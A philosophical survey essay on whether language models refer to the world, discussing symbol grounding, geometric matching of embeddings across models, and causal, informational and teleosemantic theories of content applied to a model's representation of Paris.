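*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) holds that relations among words cannot substitute for reference but could carry a derivative kind of it. When people refer to things, they leave patterns in their writing, and training turns those patterns into stable relations among numbers. On this view, a language model needs these relations to refer to Paris, but the reference originates with people. Researchers remain divided over what training on text can achieve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense.

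### Whether meaning could come later

Müller (2009) argues in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* that a purely computational system can't start with meaningless symbols and acquire meaning for them. If it computes over symbols that already have meaning, its computing can't have supplied that meaning. If the symbols are meaningless, the system starts with no beliefs, desires or other intentional states, so it could acquire meaning only through a process that doesn't involve such states.

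Müller thinks no such process exists. A token of the word "gold" is causally connected to the metal, but also to jewelers' shops and chemistry textbooks, and he holds that only a speaker's desire to refer to the metal makes it the relevant cause. He adds that Searle made things too easy for the computer, because the man in the room understands English, knows that Chinese is a language and may want to learn it, while a purely syntactic system has none of these advantages.

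The dilemma is a good objection to any account that explains how a system acquires meaning by saying that the system notices, wants or attends to things. The claim that reference always needs an intention is much more doubtful. *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* suggests that a thinker can single out an object by attending to it, without applying any concept. Müller lists attention and object tracking among the processes that already involve meaning. But if simple tracking is just a causal process, it could come before intentional states and help to explain them.

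Training a language model is another awkward case. The algorithm that adjusts the weights has no desires, so it is the kind of process Müller's argument allows. But the people who wrote the training text did have desires, and whether their intentions count as part of the process depends on where we draw its boundaries.

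## Matching the representations of different models by geometry alone

If each common word has a unique place in a model's structure, and a second model has the same structure, someone could match the words in one to the words in the other without a dictionary. Several research groups have tried this by taking embeddings from two separately trained models and having a program pair them using only distances and angles. The results are the best evidence so far of how much form constrains interpretation.

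### How the matching works

Suppose an English model's vectors for "dog", "cat" and "truck" form a triangle. A French model also has three vectors, but we can't see their labels, so we call them p, q and r.

| English model | French model | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| dog to cat | q to r | 1 |
| cat to truck | p to r | 2 |
| dog to truck | p to q | 2.5 |

"Cat" is the corner where the sides of length 1 and 2 meet, and in the French triangle that corner is r. By the same reasoning, "dog" is q and "truck" is p. Of the six ways to pair the corners, only this one preserves all three distances.

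Now suppose that the triangle in both models has sides of 1, 2 and 2, with "truck" equally far from "dog" and "cat". The vector for "truck" is still easy to find, but the other two can be paired in two ways that fit perfectly, one of which matches "dog" with "chat". Swapping "dog" and "cat" leaves every distance unchanged (it is an automorphism of the triangle), so more precise measurements wouldn't help.

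Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and their distances never agree exactly, so researchers look for the closest fit:

minimize ‖XW − PY‖² over W and P

Each row of X is an embedding from one model, and each row of Y is an embedding from the other. P reorders the rows of Y to match them with the rows of X. W rotates all the rows of X together and may also reflect them. The double bars with the exponent mean that we square every entry of the difference and add up the results. W leaves every length and angle in X unchanged, so it can't improve the fit by distorting the first model's geometry.

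P and W are each easy to find given the other. If we know P, we can factor the matrix XᵀPY into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, UΣVᵀ, and the best W is UVᵀ. If we know W, a standard algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching. Finding both together is hard, since even 30 vectors have about 2.7 × 10³² possible orderings. Programs therefore start from a guess and alternate between the two steps, and a bad guess can lead to a bad match.

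The formula has a best solution even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated. So researchers have to check a match against pairs they held back before concluding that it reflects shared structure.

### Matching text models

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, matched models that turn whole passages of text into vectors, called embeddings. Their method, vec2vec, is more flexible than a rotation. A neural network converts an embedding from one model into a shared space and then into the other model's space. During training, other networks learn to distinguish converted embeddings from real ones, while the converter learns to produce embeddings they can't distinguish. The converter also learns to recover the original embedding after converting it to the other model's space and back, and to preserve the similarities between embeddings.

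They gave the method each model's embeddings of a million passages, with no passage in both sets. The passages came from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then converted one model's embeddings of new passages into the other model's space and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. For models built on different pretrained networks, it was right between 82% and 100% of the time. Leaving the vectors unchanged scored about 0%, and so did standard matching algorithms, even though those had both models' embeddings of the same passages. For models built on the same pretrained network, leaving the vectors unchanged was already at least 99% accurate, so those pairs show little about the method.

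The method was much less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, its accuracy for models built on different networks ranged from 1% to 60%. For conversions to CLIP, a model that learned partly from images, the range was 0% to 35%. Training was unstable, and only 3 of 15 runs with unrelated models reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, but someone with no known pairs would struggle to tell which run was best.

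Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, gets similar results with little more than a rotation:

1. Center each set of vectors on its average and scale them all to the same length.
2. Sort each set into 20 clusters of similar vectors.
3. Compute the similarities among the cluster centers in each model, and find the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best. This is the triangle problem with 20 corners.
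4. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times. Describe each passage by its similarities to all the paired centers, and match it with the average of the 50 passages in the other model whose descriptions are most like it.
5. Compute the best rotation for these rough matches, apply it, match again, and keep going.

In step 3, if Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the similarities between clusters i and j in the two models, the program looks for the reordering π that maximizes

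Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ B_π(i)π(j)

With 60,000 passages in all, this method found the right one of 8,192 candidates at least 96% of the time for all 20 combinations of source and target model. A run takes under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. Dar took the vec2vec figures from the earlier paper and did not rerun vec2vec. One pair of models often gave worse matches until Dar used 30 clusters, and occasionally did so even then.

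The simpler method is also more informative about the question of form. A flexible network might distort one space until it fits another, but a rotation leaves the shape of a space unchanged, so it can match two spaces only if their shapes were already similar. (Dar averages successive rotations, so the final map is only approximately a rotation.) Two models built separately on different pretrained networks therefore arrange English passages in nearly the same way. This is not very surprising, since a good embedding model is supposed to put passages with similar meanings close together.

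### Matching images with text

An image-only model and a text-only model have less in common. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tried to match seven vision models with three language models, using photographs and captions but no information about which caption belonged to which photograph. Their method, GeoWarP, also starts by pairing clusters, but with a better algorithm. It then alternates between finding the best matching and finding the best rotation.

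The score is the fraction of wrong captions that ended up closer to a photograph than the right one. Random matching gives 0.5 and a perfect match gives 0. GeoWarP averaged 0.154, mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223, and vec2vec was usually close to random. CLIP, which learned from 400 million photographs paired with their captions, scored 0.0006. In a collection of 5,000 captions, GeoWarP would typically place about 770 wrong captions closer than the right one, and CLIP would place about 3.

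The match is coarse but far better than chance. When Schnaus and colleagues used the method to sort small pictures into ten categories by comparing them with the category names, it was right 47.4% of the time on average. When the captions came from a different dataset than the photographs, the average error rose only to 0.236, so the program was not just recovering a hidden pairing between two halves of one dataset.

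Schnaus and colleagues found that broad clusters agree more consistently across vision and language models than the neighborhoods of individual items do. They suggest that photographs and captions share some information about the world, but each also contains information the other lacks. A caption might mention a dog on a beach but not the exact color of the sand.

The captions also make the task easier than ordinary text would, because people wrote them to describe photographs. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that much text on the web doesn't describe anything visible. They found that models with similar geometry are easier to match, but the usual measures of similarity require knowing which caption goes with which image. Nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data whether a match will work.

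A few known pairs improve the result a great deal. For one combination of models, GeoWarP with 20 pairs did at least as well as five of seven rival methods with 1,000. This fits the suggestion, which Piantadosi and Hill also drew on, that a few examples could be enough to connect a language model's structure with the world. It also shows that structure alone leaves a lot undetermined. A match that places most photographs in roughly the right region could separate cities from animals but would be little use for telling Paris from Lyon.

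### Why separate models might agree

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared training data to the shadows in Plato's cave and suggested that models are recovering the world that casts the shadows. One reason they gave was that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them.

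*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* explains the mathematics behind the proposal. For two events a and b, their pointwise mutual information is

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes and leashes in 10%, they would appear together in 1% of scenes by chance. If they actually appear together in 5%, that is five times as often, so their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. If every kind of data, such as pictures or words, is a perfect one-to-one record of the same events, then any two events have the same PMI in each kind. Some training methods make the dot product of two events' vectors approximate their PMI. Two sets of vectors with identical dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection, which is what the matching methods search for.

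The assumption of perfect records is very unrealistic because many texts and images don't record anything, and the shared structure also includes words like "unicorn". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that different models share structure but denies that this structure has to match the fundamental structure of reality.

The paper's own explanation is that words used together tend to refer to things people experience together. Someone who describes a hike is likely to mention both mountains and trails, and a photograph of a trail is likely to include a mountain. On this account, models agree because they all learned from things made by people who had similar experiences of one world. The paper also warns that some of the agreement may come from the embedding methods, which use similar training objectives and ways of scaling vectors.

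If this explanation is right, a match succeeds partly because of facts about people and their surroundings. The program uses form to find the match, but the two models have similar forms because their training data had common causes.

### Søgaard's argument from translation

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks that matching results show that models have more than inferential content. He sorts the debate into five positions:

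- **Only syntax:** language models have no semantics at all, as Searle and Bender and Koller have argued.
- **Only inference:** they grasp relations among expressions but do not refer to anything. He puts Piantadosi and Hill here.
- **Reference through structure:** they also refer, because their internal structure resembles that of what they represent.
- **Reference through communication:** they also refer, because human text connects them to chains of speakers who were talking about things.
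- **Reference for chatbots only:** only models that learn from feedback in conversation refer.

Søgaard defends a view that nobody had argued for before, that structure and communication both contribute to reference. He suggests that structure naturally fixes concepts such as color, while chains of communication are better suited to proper names, so on his view geometry may not be what makes "Paris" refer to Paris.

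He rejects the syntax-only position because models are too small to memorize most of their training text and can draw inferences they have not seen. Against the inference-only position he offers this argument:

1. If language models learned only syntax or inferential semantics, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from them without any translated examples.
2. People have extracted such dictionaries.
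3. Therefore, language models learned more than syntax or inferential semantics.

The argument is valid, and earlier work on matching word vectors across languages supports its second premise. But the first premise seems false. In the triangle example, we translated "dog" using only its relations to "cat" and "truck", without any information about animals or vehicles. If inferential semantics is true and French words are related to one another roughly as their English equivalents are, we should expect unsupervised translation to succeed.

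The permutation argument makes this point clearer. Suppose we reinterpret English and French together, so that "dog" and "chien" both refer to cats, and do the same for every other pair of translations. The extracted dictionary would be the same, and every entry would still be correct. So a dictionary can record that two words have the same reference without determining what they refer to.

Matching words with images is better evidence for Søgaard's conclusion, because images are more closely connected to things. He calls a relation between words and some representation of the world "weak" referential semantics, and a relation between words and the world itself "strong". He claims evidence only for the weak kind, because he thinks nobody has direct access to the world anyway. That makes his conclusion easier to defend, but it no longer addresses how words relate to the things they refer to.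 When Nadia says that Paris is north of Lyon, she is talking about two cities, not her mental images of them.

Søgaard also answers Newman's objection that a structure can be found in almost any collection of things. He replies that the similarity measure for vectors, the cosine of the angle between them, is fixed in advance. This is a good reply when both sides of the match are sets of vectors, and the fixed measure is why the first pair of triangles had only one solution. But cities and dogs are not vectors, so there is no cosine between them. To extend the match to the things themselves, someone has to choose which relation among them corresponds to a small angle between vectors, and the geometry doesn't determine that choice.

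Another objection is that the researcher computes the rotation and the model never uses it. A language model would produce the same text if nobody had compared it with a vision model. Søgaard replies with the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that a structural correspondence can give states content when the system relies on the relations among those states and the correspondence explains its success. Søgaard cites evidence that language models use relations among their vectors to draw analogies, and that models whose structure more closely matches that of other models or knowledge bases tend to perform better.

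This answers part of the objection. Nadia can find her way with a map without computing a function from the paper to the ground, and the map's match with the ground still explains why she arrives. But the evidence is weaker than Søgaard needs, because better training could make a model both more accurate and more like other models without the likeness explaining the accuracy. And if Shea's condition is met, the content depends on what counts as success for the system, which is not a fact about geometry.

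Søgaard's argument against giving chatbots a special status is also less decisive than it looks. He imagines a language model that already converses so well that further training changes none of its parameters. The original and the chatbot are then identical, and he finds it absurd that only one of them could refer. But people who think reference depends on history will compare the two models to a real $100 bill and a perfect copy. The example assumes part of what they deny, which is that identical models must either both refer or both fail to refer.

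### Borrowing reference from a model with a camera

A matching method might still help a text-only model to refer if the other model is already connected to the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* adapts Bender and Koller's octopus story so that the octopus has a camera. The octopus makes embeddings of what it sees and tries different ways of aligning them with its embeddings of the islanders' words. Once it finds an alignment that works for some words, it can apply the same transformation to "coconut" and produce a picture of a coconut, although it has never seen one.

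This is a reasonable account of how a system could find out what words refer to. Current methods would give it a rough idea at best, but better models or a few known pairs might improve that. But it matters who does the matching. If the octopus computes the alignment and uses it to recognize coconuts, the alignment becomes part of how its words connect with things. If researchers compute the alignment and leave the language model unchanged, they learn something about the model, but the model gains no new connection to anything.

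Evidence of reference is also easily confused with what grounds it. Suppose the vector for "coconut" lines up with the vision model's vectors for coconuts. This could be good evidence that both concern coconuts, just as the similarity of two portraits may be evidence that the artists had the same sitter, but that similarity doesn't make either portrait a picture of that person. Someone who thinks reference depends partly on structure could still say that the alignment helps to ground it. Even then, the vision model's vectors must already refer to coconuts, and to explain that we would have to look at what causes them.

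Even a perfect match could pair states that refer to different things. Our language model would exactly match the one from the distant planet, although "Paris" might refer to a different city there.

### Concepts that any two minds could translate

Matching experiments show that models often agree, but not when agreement is guaranteed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about this for two idealized agents, Alice and Bob, who reason by the rules of probability. Each explains what they observe with their own hidden variables, called latents, such as the temperature that someone infers from readings of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

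Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents assign the same probabilities to the observations, and agree on how to divide them into parts, X₁ and X₂. They also assume that each agent's latent Λ accounts for everything the parts have in common, a condition called mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice's latent is "natural" if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that she could work it out from either part alone:

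Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two small patches of a photograph of a red bicycle, each with its own random specks. The color is a natural latent because Alice can learn it from either patch and, once she knows it, can learn nothing more about one patch from the other. Suppose Bob's latent is the bicycle's serial number, and the factory's records link each number to one color. The serial number also accounts for what the patches share, and it determines the color, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. But the color doesn't determine the serial number, so Bob's latent is not a function of Alice's.

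The general proof follows the same reasoning. Both patches contain the color, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's latent has to account for everything they share. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, it can tell him nothing more about X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁, and by the same argument a function of X₂. So under these assumptions, only natural latents have guaranteed translations. If the conditions hold only approximately, Bob's latent leaves a little uncertainty about Alice's.

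The theorem may help explain why matches between images and text are coarse, although it was not designed for that case. If X₁ is a photograph and X₂ is its caption, information is redundant only if someone could recover it from the photograph alone and also from the caption alone. Someone could often tell from either that there is a dog, but the caption usually doesn't give the exact shade of its fur. But natural latents do not always exist, and nobody has shown that language models and vision models satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

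Wentworth and Lorell also note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have narrowed down the possible referents before they hear the word. Natural latents are plausible candidates for what babies have found by then. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already share observations, so that her X₁ and his X₁ are the same part of the same world. Matching by geometry is meant to work without that kind of connection. The theorem explains how two minds that have it can arrive at equivalent concepts, but otherwise it only relates one agent's variables to another's, and both could be about something else.

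## Accounts that add causes, functions and history

Our language model and its double from the distant planet have the same numbers, internal roles and geometry. They differ only in where their training text came from. Many philosophers think such differences help determine what a state is about. Their theories appeal to causes outside the system and events in its past, and try to describe these without semantic terms.

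Each theory completes the sentence "State S represents X if ...". In what follows, S is a pattern of activation that a language model computes when Nadia types "Paris". S might represent the city, or only something about text, such as the word "Paris" or the words likely to appear near it. In the second case, S would have content but no connection to the world beyond language.

### Information

Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone notices it. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this relation. On his definition, S carries the information that X is the case when

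P(X | S, k) = 1 and P(X | k) < 1,

where k covers the background conditions. Information of this kind is never false, so Dretske couldn't simply say that S represents whatever it carries information about. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, he said that S represents what it carries information about at the end of a learning period. Suppose Nadia learned her mental symbol for horses as a child, while a parent corrected her, until only horses caused it. The symbol then means *horse*, and she is wrong when a cow causes it on a dark night years later.

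Fodor objected that if a cow had wandered past on a dark night during the lessons, it would have caused the symbol too. So even then, the symbol guaranteed only that a horse or such a cow was there. It is also unclear when learning stops. In 1988 Dretske revised the theory so that a symbol S represents X if S gained control over some movement because it indicated X. This gives S a function, and it no longer matters exactly when learning ended.

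A language model has a clearer learning period than a child, because developers eventually stop adjusting its weights. But suppose 95% of the passages that produce S concern the French capital and the rest concern Paris, Texas. Given S, the probability that a passage concerns the French capital is 0.95, and Dretske's condition requires 1. Some philosophers require only that S raise the probability of X, but then S carries information about too many things, including the Texan city and the Eiffel Tower. It carries even more about the word "Paris", which appears in nearly every passage that produces S.

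Permanent facts raise another difficulty. Paris is always north of Lyon, so this fact arguably already has a probability of 1, which S can't raise. A theorist could instead check across many cities whether some number in the model rises with a city's latitude. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study that found such patterns in the Llama-2 models. But the number would also rise with the latitude that people have written down for each city, which in accurate text is the same as the city's actual latitude.

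### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor thought that the right and wrong causes of a symbol differ in how they depend on each other. Cows on dark nights cause Nadia's horse symbol only because horses cause it and those cows look like horses. With better eyesight she would stop mistaking cows for horses, and horses would still cause the symbol. On Fodor's theory, S represents X if

- it is a law that Xs cause S;
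- anything else that causes S does so only because Xs do; and
- Xs would still cause S if those other things did not.

S misrepresents when a dependent cause produces it. The theory needs no learning period, and its simplest form doesn't involve history.

Critics often complain that the theory doesn't explain why the causes depend on one another in this way. Perhaps cows cause the symbol only because Nadia takes them for horses, and taking something for a horse already involves content. Fodor answered that, however the dependence comes about, his condition is sufficient for content and contains no semantic terms. This meets his own demand, but someone could accept that the dependence guarantees content and still not see why it does.

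Causes between the horse and the symbol are also a problem. Horses affect Nadia through patterns of light on her retinas, and if those patterns didn't cause the symbol, horses wouldn't either. The theory therefore seems to imply that the symbol represents patterns of light. Fodor replied that horses produce an endless variety of patterns and that the symbol doesn't depend on any particular one.

The word "Paris" is also a nearer cause of S than the city is, and here Fodor's reply is less convincing. If the French renamed their capital, the old word would still produce S in a model with fixed weights, but articles that used the new name might not. If the old word stopped producing S, the city would lose its main way of producing S. The city's link with S therefore depends on the word's link and not the other way round, which suggests that S represents the word.

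Fodor's reply would help if many expressions produced S. In research that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, the same features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. A pattern that responded to "Paris", "the capital of France" and the Chinese name would not depend on any one expression. If those expressions had nothing in common except their connection with the city, Fodor's theory would support the view that S represents the city. But they also occur in similar contexts, which is how a model can learn to treat them alike, so S may represent a pattern of usage.

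### Selected functions

A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so. On the most common account of biological function, it has this function because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals to survive and reproduce. Philosophers call a theory of content "teleosemantic" if it relies on functions of this kind.

Ruth Millikan, who developed the best-known version from 1984 onward, determines what a state represents by looking at the mechanisms that use it. Roughly, a state S represents X if, in the past cases that explain why those mechanisms still exist, they did their job because X was the case when S occurred. Her favorite example is the dance a bee uses to direct other bees to nectar. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the dance does its job because its properties map onto the nectar's location. A dance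 that sends bees to an empty field is false because it doesn't match the world in the way that made earlier dances useful.

A state's past success is often consistent with more than one view of what it represents. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their natural surroundings were mostly edible. On Millikan's approach, the toad's state represents food, because only food explains how snapping kept toads alive. Karen Neander focuses on what the perceptual state responds to, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that on her view the state represents small, dark, moving objects. If she is right, a toad that snaps at a moving dark pellet has perceived it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

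In a language model, training takes the place of natural selection. Mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes keep what works. If they are right, S can have a function. On Millikan's approach, the toad's state is about food rather than dark objects because food kept toads alive. But for a model that has only gone through pretraining, the same approach seems to imply that S is about text rather than the city, because S was kept for helping to predict text.

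### Task functions and correspondence

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines functions with relations that a system can exploit. In his sense, a system has a task function if it brings about some outcome robustly, from various starting points and despite disturbances, and if its having done so in the past helps to explain why it does so now. Evolution, learning from feedback and the system's own survival can all supply that explanation. S then represents X if one of two relations explains how the system performs its task:

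- **Correlation:** S tends to occur when X is the case, and the system uses S in a way that benefits from this.
- **Structural correspondence:** relations among S and other internal states match relations among X and other things, and the system's processing relies on those internal relations.

The system is in error when S occurs without X or when the internal relations don't match, and these errors help explain its failures.

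Suppose a model stores a number v for each of three cities: 4.9 for Paris, 4.6 for Lyon and 4.3 for Marseille. For any two of them,

v(a) > v(b) if and only if a is north of b.

Suppose also that the model compares these numbers to answer questions about which city is further north, and that training reinforced correct answers. The match between the numbers and geography then explains why the model answers correctly. If the model stored 5.2 for Lyon, it would misrepresent Lyon as north of Paris and so give Nadia a wrong answer. Newman's objection has less force here. The same three numbers also match three spoons in order of length, but their lengths don't explain why the model is right about cities.

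The result still depends on what counts as success. The numbers represent latitudes if the task is to say which city is further north, but they may represent only a feature of what people write if the task is to continue text as people would. Both tasks have the same correct answers as long as the text is accurate. So whether S represents Paris depends on whether training ever included a task in which success depends on the city itself.

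### From text to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can do this. They require S to carry information about X and to persist because it carries that information. They think language models easily meet the first condition. Many people who wrote the training text had been to Paris or read about it, so a causal chain runs from the city through their writing to S. The chain is indirect, but most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are still about uranium even though their connection with it is also indirect.

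The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards only the prediction of tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function and ask whether its states could also have an ultimate function that involves the world. Their main argument concerns the feedback that developers use after pretraining. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one. When the question is whether Paris or Lyon is further north, they prefer "Paris". A common method called direct preference optimization then adjusts the weights to reduce

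−log σ(β [log (p(A) / p₀(A)) − log (p(B) / p₀(B))])

Preference training makes a preferred answer more probable relative to another answer. Patterns that help the model give accurate answers therefore persist, and the accuracy of answers about cities depends on where the cities are. The model can still make mistakes, because a state keeps its function even when it fails to perform it.

However, the formula uses only the judges' choices. If they all believed that Lyon was further north, training would reinforce the wrong answer. One could therefore argue that S acquires the function of indicating what judges approve of. A defender can reply that judges usually prefer an answer because it is true, and that a pupil's beliefs are about geography even though a teacher's approval shaped them. This reply is reasonable where judges check the facts. But training reinforces an approved answer even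 when it is false, which is a difficulty for a theory that derives functions from what training reinforced.

The case is stronger when the feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that control robots. Developers train these models on images, language and records of movement, and some internal states persist because they help the robot bring about a particular result.

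Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training could determine whether a model's states have content, since pretraining accounts for most of what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that simple animals have states with content, while an impressive system might have none. The reply is sound, but their account may give content to some of a model's states and not others. S existed before the judges saw any answers, and if none of the judges' comparisons depended on S, the feedback gave it no new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains in which the feedback emphasized accuracy.

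Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone could be enough in some domains. People can report the same facts in many sentences, so a model can need fewer resources to predict these sentences by tracking the facts than by memorizing every sentence. For example, 1,000 cities yield 999,000 sentences of the form "A is north of B", but the cities' 1,000 latitudes determine which are true.

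The best example for these accounts is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed states that track whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers altered one of these states, the model's predictions changed to suit a board altered in the same way. The states seem to persist because they track the board, so tracking it may be their function.

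This result doesn't carry over easily to text about Paris. A list of moves determines the position on the board, even if nobody ever placed a piece on one, but text about Paris doesn't determine which city it is about, as the distant planet example shows. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are a special case because they have explicit rules and a fixed stock of pieces and positions. Grindrod adds that a model could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing. This shows that good prediction doesn't always require tracking the world, but pretraining may still produce states that have the function of tracking it. A function depends on what explains success in the actual case, and people wrote that Paris is north of Lyon largely because it is.

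Because functions depend on history, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if a new model's random starting weights happened to match those of a fully trained model, its states would represent nothing until some training gave them functions. They also imagine a model that goes through pretraining only and ends up, by luck, with the same weights as one that also learned from judges. It would have whatever content pretraining can supply, but not the content that the other model gained from its judges. On this view, content doesn't supervene on form. Anyone who thinks that identical machines must represent the same things will see this as a reason to reject the theory, but will then have to say what the model from the distant planet represents.

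A camera or a robot body isn't enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that training CLIP on photographs and captions gave its states any function beyond matching the two. In SayCan, a robot carries out steps that a language model proposes, but the model doesn't learn from the robot's successes and failures, so they conclude that the model's states gain no new content from the robot. In the blog post, they also suggest that a model's training is so unlike human learning that the contents of the model's states may be partly "alien", in which case S might represent something for which people have no word.

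### Evidence from several theories at once

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from different theories and argue that language models meet each one. On their account, the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models produce, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

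Their evidence about structure includes an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on how GPT-3 handles directions. Patel and Pavlick gave the model grids of 0s with a single 1, along with words for where the 1 was. After examples that used only northerly or easterly directions, the model could also label positions to the south and west. It adapted when they rotated the grids. GPT-3 had evidently learned how the directions were related before it was given any grids. But a grid of digits is still text, so the experiment connects "north" with part of a printed pattern, not with the direction from Lyon to Paris.

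Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a model can represent things without direct causal contact with them. A fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the coming storm, and the reading represents the storm although neither causes the other. S could likewise represent Paris without direct contact.

This is a good reply to a simple causal theory. But most of the five conditions are only necessary for representation, and the evidence for them comes from different models. To show that S represents Paris, somebody would have to find a state in one model that met every condition of a complete theory, where X is the city and not the text. Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favorable results, such as models that learn that A is B and then fail to answer as if B is A. They allow that representation may come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some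 conditions slightly. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, since it is unclear whether the models' behavior reflects stable goals.

### What outputs can inherit from a language community

The meaning of a model's outputs is separate from the content of its internal states. Someone who speaks no French could read "Paris est au nord de Lyon" aloud from a phonetic card, and his thoughts wouldn't explain what the sentence means. A photocopier has no thoughts, but its copy of a Paris guidebook is still about Paris.

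Grindrod doubts that pretraining gives a model's internal states content but thinks its outputs are meaningful anyway, because its words belong to a language that already has meaning. The philosopher Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal with the thing named and can add new information about it, and consumers, who rely on what producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we still refer to him. Grindrod proposes that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Its flexible answers show that it has stored what people associate with "Paris", but the name's connection to the city depends on people who deal with the city. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation could settle what an ambiguous word meant.

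Millikan's theory supports the same conclusion in a different way. People keep using a word because it serves both speakers and hearers, and each new use belongs to that history whatever the speaker has in mind. The word's history plays a part when a model trained on a vast record of its use produces "Paris", but not when an ant happens to trace the word in the sand. Grindrod concedes that a word's history affects a model rather differently from how it affects a person.

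The meaning of a new sentence needs more explanation than the meaning of a single word, since nobody may have written the sentence before. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a program that copies words at random from a library. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program printed "Paris is north of Lyon", the sentence as a whole would be an accident and wouldn't inherit a meaning from the library. They think a whole sentence can inherit meaning if the process that produces it is sensitive to whether its source text is intelligible. Language models seem to meet this condition, because they produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text and would produce gibberish after training on gibberish. A sentence doesn't have to be true to inherit meaning this way, since "Lyon is north of Paris" is also intelligible.

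New names are harder to account for. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody in the training text had used it for him, the name can't have inherited that reference.

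They ask whether the reference could have come from the people who gave feedback, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the answer, and find problems with each suggestion. The person who wrote the prompt can't be essential, for example, because a random process could have produced the same prompt. They consider readers the most promising option. But if a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and came only before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but it still wouldn't be an English word.

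Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem disappears if the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behavior well, so it can have them without being conscious. But this answer explains the name's reference by the content of an intention, and a naturalist would still have to explain that content without semantic terms. One could also reply that "Marion Starlight" abbreviates a description, as Russell thought names do, and that the words in the description have inherited their meanings. But a name probably can't abbreviate a description unless someone introduces it for that purpose.

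### Whether missing intentions make outputs meaningless

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that a speaker's intentions must select a meaning on each occasion, so a history of use is not enough. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and would naturally take her words in the sense that makes them true. Yet most people would say that Sita said something false, which suggests that what she was thinking determines what she said.

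The paper argues that models have nothing that could play this role, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true only of the initial embedding, since later activations for "bat" can differ between a story about a cave and one about a baseball game. The paper makes a better point when it says that vectors can be interpreted in many ways, so a difference between two vectors doesn't by itself make one of them about animals. But Millikan, Shea and others have tried to explain what would make such a state about animals, and the paper can't simply assume that their theories fail.

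Theories that do without intentions have their own difficulties with ambiguity. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that a name in a system's output can refer to the main source of the information the system associates with that name. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that a model telling a man called Muhammad his credit score might then refer to a famous boxer, and a model giving directions in Paris, Texas might refer to Paris, France. A defender of this theory could answer that the information active in the model during a conversation about Texas has a different source, but would have to show that it does.

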